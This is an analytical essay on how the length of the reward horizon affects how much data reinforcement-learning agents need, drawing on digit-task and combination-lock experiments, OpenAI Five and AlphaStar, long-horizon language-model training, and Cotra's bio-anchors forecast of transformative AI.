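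Hilton and colleagues consider a longer horizon a plausible reason for the gap. The comparison cannot confirm this, since playing Dota 2 also takes many more skills than recognising digits. The researchers suggest that data needs depend on how long rewards are delayed for the skills the agent is learning at the time, and that the discount factor sets only an upper limit on this horizon. The delay may grow during training. An agent might first learn to land a killing blow, which brings a reward in a second, and later to control the flow of creeps, which brings one after minutes.

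They also roughly estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of Dota 2 to match a very wide network trained on 5 billion interactions, which makes people 100 to 1,000 times more efficient with data. However, the networks started from random weights, while people bring a lifetime of experience to the game.

Hilton and colleagues treat these results as support for Cotra's effective horizon length, with a correction. They isolated one of its components, the delay, and found that data needs are proportional to it only once the fixed part of the data requirement is negligible. They say it is unclear whether any realistic task reaches that point. They did not test sparse rewards, which could make long tasks need more data than the linear relationship implies, and they note that the other components of effective horizon length might change the exponent too.

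### When more data does not help

In the digit task, an agent with a longer horizon could reach the same accuracy by training on more data. But *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) found that on some long tasks, a thousand times more data brought little improvement.

Their agents learned offline, from recordings alone, as in *AlphaStar Unplugged*. The four simulated robotics tasks were moving eight cubes into place, solving two versions of a button puzzle, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The reward indicated only whether the robot had reached its goal. For each task, the team trained agents with four standard methods on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion timesteps of varied behaviour from scripted robots.

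All four methods failed completely on the eight-cube task, and their success on other tasks often levelled off far below 100%. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, did better on some tasks but still did not fully solve them. The recordings probably didn't cause these failures, because the same methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts.

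To find out why, Park and colleagues built a simpler task, a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions in a row. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the end. The training data covered all the positions evenly, so the agent did not have to find the combination by trial and error.

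The experiment compared two versions of the same algorithm: one bootstrapped from an estimate of future reward after every step, and the other added up 64 real rewards first. In the longest lock, carrying information back from the end takes a chain of about 4,096 estimates with the one-step version and 64 with the 64-step version.

Suppose each target is wrong by 0.01 in the same direction. By the start of the lock, the one-step version has accumulated an error of about 41, and the 64-step version an error of 0.64. At the first position, the correct action is better than the wrong one by only 1 point, because a mistake there wastes one step. If the one-step version's error differs even slightly between the two actions, the agent can easily choose the wrong one.

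The measurements fitted this explanation. As the lock grew longer, the one-step version's performance dropped faster than the other version's. Both versions predicted their immediate targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values. The errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

On the robotics tasks, using several real rewards before each estimate substantially improved many results. Hierarchical policies, which choose subgoals first, helped on different tasks. SHARSA, which combined the two, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks. It did not master them all even with a billion timesteps, and more data did not always improve its results.

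Value errors cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the failing methods was pure imitation, which has no value function. It made progress on the eight cubes only after the team gave it subgoals. Park and colleagues suggest that the right action toward a distant goal is harder to represent because it depends on everything in between. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), however, imitation agents got worse at reaching nearby goals when they trained on increasingly distant ones, but some continued to perform well when distant goals were mixed with enough near ones. The paper concludes that distance alone does not explain the decline.

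Shortening the horizon also has drawbacks. The multi-step method treats the rewards that followed in the recorded data as what the agent should expect, so it assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to the best possible over each short stretch. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies three ways that horizon reduction can prevent an algorithm from finding the best policy.

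### Longer puzzles for language models

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, by researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and Yonsei University, varies the length of the task itself. The team built tasks that have the same rules and need the same kind of reasoning, but differ in how many actions a solution takes. In Sudoku, for example, they changed the number of empty cells. According to LabIndex, a site that summarises research, most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and the other tasks were the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and a simulated web shop.

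Lengthening the tasks was enough on its own to make training unstable. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that performance collapsed during training on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells, the third and fourth of seven lengths, but not on the two shorter lengths. The researchers attribute the instability to both exploration and credit assignment.

The difficulty of exploration is easy to calculate if a puzzle counts as solved only when every cell is right and the model has the same chance of getting each cell right.

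| Chance of filling a cell correctly | 20 cells | 30 cells | 45 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.12% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 36% | 21% | 10% |
| 99% | 82% | 74% | 64% |

A model that fills in each cell correctly 80% of the time solves a 20-cell puzzle about once in 87 attempts and a 45-cell puzzle about once in 23,000. At 99% accuracy per cell, it solves the longer puzzle about 64% of the time. The amount of data needed to learn a long task therefore depends strongly on how competent the model is when training begins, and a model can gain that competence by training on short puzzles first.

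The study found that reducing the horizon worked, and that models trained this way also did better on longer puzzles, which the researchers call horizon generalization. WisPaper reports that a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45, though models did not generalize to puzzles that required a solving technique they had not learned.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports a less encouraging result with the same small model. After supervised training on four-step tasks, the model completed all of the four-step tasks, 25% of the eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step tasks. It was less accurate on individual steps after the fourth. When the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps, its accuracy on these later steps was 69% in eight-step tasks and 50% in sixteen-step tasks. At 69% accuracy per step,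 the chance of getting four steps right is about 22%, close to the observed 25%. The longer tasks also required the model to keep track of more accumulated material, so length was not the only difference. Training directly on longer tasks improved the results.

Neither study measures how many attempts a model needs to reach a fixed level of skill at each length, so neither has a result comparable to the straight line in the digit task. A collapse may also depend on the training algorithm. *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* describes a 14-billion-parameter model that learned from the final outcome of long coding tasks, without extra signals for assigning credit. In February 2026 it topped the public leaderboard of AppWorld, a test of such tasks, with 86.9% on the normal set and 67.6% on the harder one. Its designers kept the training data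 fresh and penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar.

### Three ways a long horizon raises the cost

All of these experiments show that a longer horizon can make learning harder even when the task's rules stay the same. How much harder varies between experiments, largely because they test different difficulties.

| | Why a longer horizon hurts | How the difficulty grows | What helps |
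|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The agent rarely completes a successful sequence, so it has little success to learn from | Exponentially with the number of decisions that must all be right, if the chance of getting each right is fixed | Demonstrations, shaped rewards, shorter practice tasks, bundled actions |
| Gradient noise | Events an action did not cause affect its credit | In proportion to the horizon in the digit task, on top of a fixed cost | More data, a good value function |
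| Accumulated value error | Each estimate inherits the errors of the estimates after it | With the number of estimates in the chain | More real rewards between estimates, subgoals |

In Hilton and colleagues' digit task, gradient noise is the only difficulty that a longer horizon adds. A random guess earns a reward one time in ten, so exploration is easy, and with λ at 1 the algorithm makes almost no use of later value estimates. This is why the data needed grew only linearly with the horizon. Extrapolating from this result would underestimate the data needed for a task in which success is rare.

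In the combination lock, the data already covered every position and each action always had the same result, so exploration and chance cannot explain why the one-step version did worse, but accumulated value error can. Accumulated error also explains why the studies disagree most sharply about whether more data helps. Averaging over more samples reduces random noise, but if every estimate copies an error from the next one, recording the same situation again may not remove that error.

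The language-model puzzles involve both hard exploration and noise, and the results so far do not separate their effects. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) attributes the instability of such training mainly to noise, and argues that the variance of the final reward can grow exponentially with the horizon. That cannot be true of a reward that is always 0 or 1, because its variance never exceeds 0.25. With such a reward, any exponential effect more likely comes from the falling chance of any success. An experiment could supply successful solutions at every puzzle length. If long puzzles still destabilised training, exploration could not be the only cause.

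Longer horizons improved OpenAI Five's play, even though it also depended on long chains of value estimates. Unlike Park and colleagues' agents, it kept generating new games, which could correct those estimates. Park and colleagues tested only offline agents, so it is unknown how much of the ceiling they found would remain under self-play.

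## What the cases share and what they imply for forecasts

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both learned to win long games, but their developers made different choices on nearly everything that affects how much data an agent needs to learn from a distant reward.

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar, *Nature* version |
|---|---|---|
| Typical game | 45 minutes, about 20,000 decisions | 10 minutes, about 1,600 decisions |
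| Discounting | Reward horizon raised from 1 to 14 minutes | None |
| Intermediate rewards | Gold, experience, health, buildings and others | None for events in the game; pseudo-rewards for following a human plan |
| Human data | No imitation; scripts for items and some other decisions | 971,000 replays, plus human data throughout reinforcement learning |
| Opponents | Latest version in 80% of games, earlier versions in 20% | Twelve agents in training and almost 900 saved players |
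| New play | About 45,000 years; about 7,400 for Rerun (estimate) | About 1,100 years per agent, 13,000 for the league (estimate) |
| Compute | About 7 × 10²² operations | About 10²³ operations (Cotra's estimate) |

The compute figures are only roughly comparable, because OpenAI's leaves out the GPUs that chose the heroes' actions.

Both agents learned a value function, which let them train on game fragments shorter than 35 seconds without waiting for the game's final result. Both also faced opponents that improved along with them. An agent learns little from winning if it wins every game, so playing near-equals helped by keeping the results dependent on how well the agent played.

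Finally, both agents could practise in as many copies of the game as their developers could pay for. Rerun played 7,400 years of Dota 2 in 55 days, about 49,000 times as fast as one team playing in real time. AlphaStar's league ran 192,000 matches at once. Berner and colleagues hypothesise that their methods can solve any continuous, zero-sum contest between two teams that a computer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies, a description that fits many games but few jobs.

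### How the horizon enters Cotra's forecast

In Cotra's formula, training compute is proportional to the effective horizon length, so a horizon ten times as long requires ten times as much compute for a model of any given size.

Her central values for a transformative system are 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. With the constants from her worked example, K = 1,700 and a = 0.8, a model of that size needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ learning opportunities. If each took one subjective second, training would take 6.5 × 10³⁰ operations. She divides the possible horizons into three categories, each covering a thousandfold range, and treats every tenfold step within a category as equally likely.

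| Category | Effective horizon | Middle value | Operations at the middle value | Cotra's median | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ | 15% |

Her medians differ from the simple products because she combined whole probability distributions, not just central values. Her text gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long category, but the width and median she states fit a lower end of 12 days. She assigns the remaining 35% to estimates based on the human genome, a human lifetime and the whole of evolution, and to the possibility that all of these are too low.

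Cotra's argument for the long category is about learning to learn. She thinks a single transformative model would probably have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person. Standard training needs far more examples than people do, so she expects developers to train models that have their own, faster way of learning. Evolution presumably did something similar for animals, and the test of how well an animal learned was whether it survived and reproduced, which took months or years. She takes this as a reason to expect a similarly long effective horizon.

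She also considers tasks that mix skills with different delays. Suppose a fraction q of the training examples involve skills with one-second feedback, the same fraction of the remainder involve skills with ten-second feedback, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average wait is about 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Alternatively, a fixed share of the training examples may have to involve long-range behaviour. If 1% of the examples take a year each, the average is almost four days even if the rest take no time.

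Her remarks on games suggest a short average horizon. In StarCraft, a player uses reflexes continuously, tactics several times a game and strategy over the whole game. She expects agents to become better at reflexes than at strategy, because they practice reflexes far more.

However, neither agent tests the argument about learning to learn. Each was trained on one game and never had to master an unfamiliar one after a few hours of play. Even if Dota 2 has an effective horizon of seconds, the long category could still be right for a system that has to learn new jobs quickly.

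### Three readings of Dota 2's horizon

For Rerun, Dota 2's effective horizon could be 45 minutes (the whole game), 6 minutes (the longest reward horizon Rerun used), or about 3 seconds (the wait for useful feedback). Multiplying each value by the number of learning opportunities predicts how much play Rerun needed. By the earlier estimate, Rerun actually played for about 7,400 years, or 25 minutes for each of its 159 million parameters.

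The prediction also depends on how many learning opportunities a network needs. In one rough calculation, Cotra assumes one example per parameter. Her fitted formula gives about 39 examples per parameter for a network as small as Rerun's.

| Reading of the horizon | Predicted play at one example per parameter | Predicted play from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Whole game, 45 minutes | 14,000 years | 530,000 years |
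| Reward horizon, 6 minutes | 1,800 years | 71,000 years |
| Wait for feedback, 3 seconds | 15 years | 590 years |

At one example per parameter, using the whole game as the horizon gives the closest prediction of how much play Rerun needed, within a factor of two. The reward horizon gives about a quarter of the actual amount, and the three-second wait gives far too little. With the fitted formula, the prediction is about 70 times too high for the whole game, almost ten times too high for the reward horizon, and about thirteen times too low for the three-second wait. The formula would match Rerun's actual play at a horizon of about 38 seconds.

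AlphaStar did not discount future rewards, so its reward horizon was the whole ten-minute game. For that horizon, the fitted formula predicts over 100,000 years of play. One agent played an estimated 1,100 years, or 4,500 if each main agent is assigned a third of the league's total. Human replays could explain part of this gap, because imitating them gave the agent feedback on every action.

Cotra's totals, 400,000 years of experience for AlphaStar and 7,000 for OpenAI Five, would lead to a different conclusion. But the training speed that Vinyals and colleagues report allows at most about 27,000 years for the entire league, and OpenAI gave 45,000 years for OpenAI Five. In Cotra's formula, 400,000 years would imply an effective horizon of 38 minutes for AlphaStar, almost four times the length of a game, whereas 1,100 years implies about six seconds. Her broader point still holds, because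 professional players train for a few years and both agents needed hundreds of times as much.

### Why total play does not identify the horizon

Twenty-five minutes per parameter is a little over half a Dota 2 game. The total could reflect an effective horizon as long as a whole game, but it could also come from a task with a much shorter one.

In the digit experiment by Hilton and colleagues, the data an agent needed was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. If Dota 2 works the same way, Rerun's total of 25 minutes per parameter does not show how much is due to the game's difficulty and how much to its horizon. It could be 24 minutes for difficulty and 1 for the horizon, or the reverse. If games became twice as long without becoming harder, Rerun would need 26 minutes per parameter in the first case and 49 in the second.

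The agent could easily need a lot of data however short the reward horizon is. Even if an expert scored every action immediately, the agent would still have to learn what 17 heroes can do, how their abilities combine and how to fight with them in thousands of situations.

Agents also need more data when their opponents keep improving. A strategy that used to win may start to lose, so the agent has to keep learning after it has mastered the basics. The StarCraft II figures also depend on whose play we count. AlphaStar's own training comes to four minutes of play per parameter, which is less than half a game. Including the exploiters' training raises that to 17 minutes, or almost two games.

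Inefficient training also increases the total amount of data used. Rerun might have needed only eight minutes per parameter with smaller batches. SCC, the later StarCraft II agent, used 19 seconds per parameter, a thirteenth of AlphaStar's figure. SCC had an easier task, but its games weren't short enough to explain the whole difference.

An estimate of the horizon based on total play also depends on the agent's skill level. For Rerun, the estimate would be more than three times as large at a TrueSkill of 258 as at 210, even though the length of the game had not changed.

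A better test would be to train new agents from random weights on shortened games, perhaps with weaker buildings. OpenAI and DeepMind have reported no such experiment for these games. Until someone runs one, the three readings of the horizon span a 900-fold range, nearly the width of one of Cotra's categories. The longest reading, the whole game, falls in her medium category, and the other two fall in her short one.

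### The case for learning from short stretches

The agents give some reason for optimism about long tasks. OpenAI Five's training credited each action mainly with what happened in the next three seconds, but the agent won games lasting more than 45 minutes. Tencent's Honor of Kings agent, trained with a reward horizon of about a minute, beat professionals.

Cotra describes several ways to shorten the effective horizon of ordinary work:

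- People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents praise a child for doing homework. A small network can learn to predict their approval and then score a larger model's work many times over.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together to reach a decision. Developers can then train it to produce the final decision directly.
- Skills learned on short problems may extend to long ones. A model that has worked out the rules of addition can add numbers longer than any it has seen.
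- The agent may have to act only at the start. After recommending an investment, it needn't keep running while the company succeeds or fails.

Customer service is her example of a job that needs only a short reward horizon. A call usually lasts a few minutes, and the right response often depends on the last thing the customer said. Much of the training would teach the model to produce sensible English, and it can get feedback on every word.

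This argument also has a limit. The game agents could learn from a short fragment without waiting for the game's result because their value function was accurate, and it became accurate through tens of millions of complete games. For a year-long project, the same approach would require either millions of finished projects or some other source of reliable estimates.

Records of past projects could help in the way that human replays helped AlphaStar. But agents trained only on recorded StarCraft II games were much weaker than the final AlphaStar.

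### The price of practice

A more pessimistic reading is that long tasks are practical to learn only with cheap simulation, a clear score, and either shaped rewards designed by experts or recordings of human play. Both agents met these conditions, and the versions trained without shaped rewards or human data were far weaker.

Simulation would be the hardest of these to replace. Running more copies of a task gives an agent more experience but doesn't make each copy finish sooner. Credit for a result moves back through the value estimates over many rounds of play, and in Dota 2 a round took at most two hours. If a project takes a year, the first results arrive after a year, and an agent that then changes its approach may wait another year to find out whether the change worked.

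Cotra's sketch of long-horizon training has the same problem. She imagines several copies of an agent competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, in episodes that last years of subjective time. She expects that developers would have to run the model fast enough to fit a few of those years into perhaps a few hours, with human interaction supplying only a tiny share of the data. That could work for her other examples, writing novels and proving theorems, if people judged only the finished product, but not for tasks where the agent has to wait for a crop to grow or a patient to recover.

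Vinyals and colleagues suggest that their methods could matter for personal assistants, self-driving cars and robots, because these also have to choose among many actions in real time with incomplete information. This comparison is based on what makes StarCraft II hard and leaves out how easily an agent can practice the game. A self-driving car can't learn from a million failures on real roads. Simulators can supply some of the missing practice, as they did for the robot hand that OpenAI trained to handle a Rubik's cube, but the simulation has to be close enough to reality for the skill to carry over.

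Clear scores are also scarce outside games. OpenAI's designers could check whether rewarding gold and towers led to more wins, because each game of Dota 2 has a clear winner. A company that rewards an AI manager for quarterly sales may not find out for years, if ever, whether this was good for the business.

The pessimistic reading accurately describes what these two projects depended on. It is weaker as a prediction about other systems, because neither agent was trained on anything beyond its game. OpenAI Five had to learn that towers matter from the rewards it got for destroying them. A system that could read a guide to the game might need far less practice, though the StarCraft II and Dota 2 results don't show how much less.

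### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's framework has now been in use long enough for people to compare some of its assumptions with what happened. The most detailed reckoning here is Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post that calls the report prescient about the growth of data centres but finds its headline date, in the 2050s, no longer plausible. (The post writes of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning roughly AI as capable as people, where the report has transformative AI.)

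The post mainly blames the estimate of algorithmic progress, the improvements that let developers get the same performance from less compute. Cotra relied largely on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years. She suspected progress on a transformative task would be slower and assumed about 30% a year. Epoch later estimated algorithmic progress at 200% a year. Astral Codex Ten explains that image recognition was by then an easy task with little left to improve.

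Because of this error and some smaller ones, the estimated growth in effective compute (the amount of compute combined with how efficiently developers use it) was 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. Correcting algorithmic progress alone would raise the 3.6 to about 8.3. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, the predicted date for AGI moved to 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current expectations, but those are also forecasts, so the 2030 date has not yet been tested against events.

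The post also argues that the choice of horizon hardly matters, because keeping only the estimate with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. That is true of the average, since that medium category lies near the middle, but being wrong about the horizon could still matter. The table shows when effective compute would reach each of Cotra's medians if it started at 10²³ operations in 2020 and grew at a constant rate.

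| Horizon category | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long | 2047 | 2035 |

These dates are illustrations, since neither growth rate has to last. Faster growth reduces the effect of the horizon but doesn't remove it. Moving from the short median to the long one adds thirteen years at the slower rate and seven at the faster. The two medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, while the full distance that Astral Codex Ten describes is twelve.

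Some algorithmic progress may consist of shortening the horizon. If developers find a way to give useful feedback after a minute instead of an hour, a forecaster could record this as a smaller H or as more efficient training, but should not count it as both. Cotra anticipated this when she wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable over time. We therefore can't tell from the error in her date whether her horizons were too long.

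### What language-model agents add

Language models start with far broader human data than AlphaStar's replays. GPT-3, the leading model when Cotra wrote, had trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which she equated to about 3,000 years of reading. It received feedback on its prediction of each token. She reported that several researchers thought this kind of training might account for most of the cost of a transformative system, which would then need little further practice for particular jobs. She also expected developers to improve coding models through reinforcement learning, rewarding code that ran and passed its tests. Software suits reinforcement learning well because a computer can run many copies of a task at once and check much of the work automatically.

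The agents of 2025 and 2026 can complete software tasks that take people hours. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person about 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for this 50% time horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) later analysed its statistical assumptions and found that most reasonable alternatives lower the recent 50% estimates but generally keep them within their very wide confidence intervals.

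Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped, while METR's is the amount of human work a finished model can replace, which the model usually does much faster than a person. Astral Codex Ten takes results like METR's to rule out Cotra's short category, since AI systems have moved on from tasks that take seconds to tasks that take hours. But a model could learn mainly from feedback on single words and short exercises and still complete a five-hour task. If so, its success would be evidence for a short effective horizon.

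Hours-long software tasks therefore strengthen the case that long work doesn't always require training on equally long episodes. They are weaker evidence about work that is slow to simulate or hard to score. To compare the training these tasks required with Rerun's 25 minutes per parameter, forecasters would need to know how long the training episodes were and how many attempts the model made. They can't get either number from a time horizon, because one model could have needed a few thousand practice tasks and another with the same time horizon many millions.
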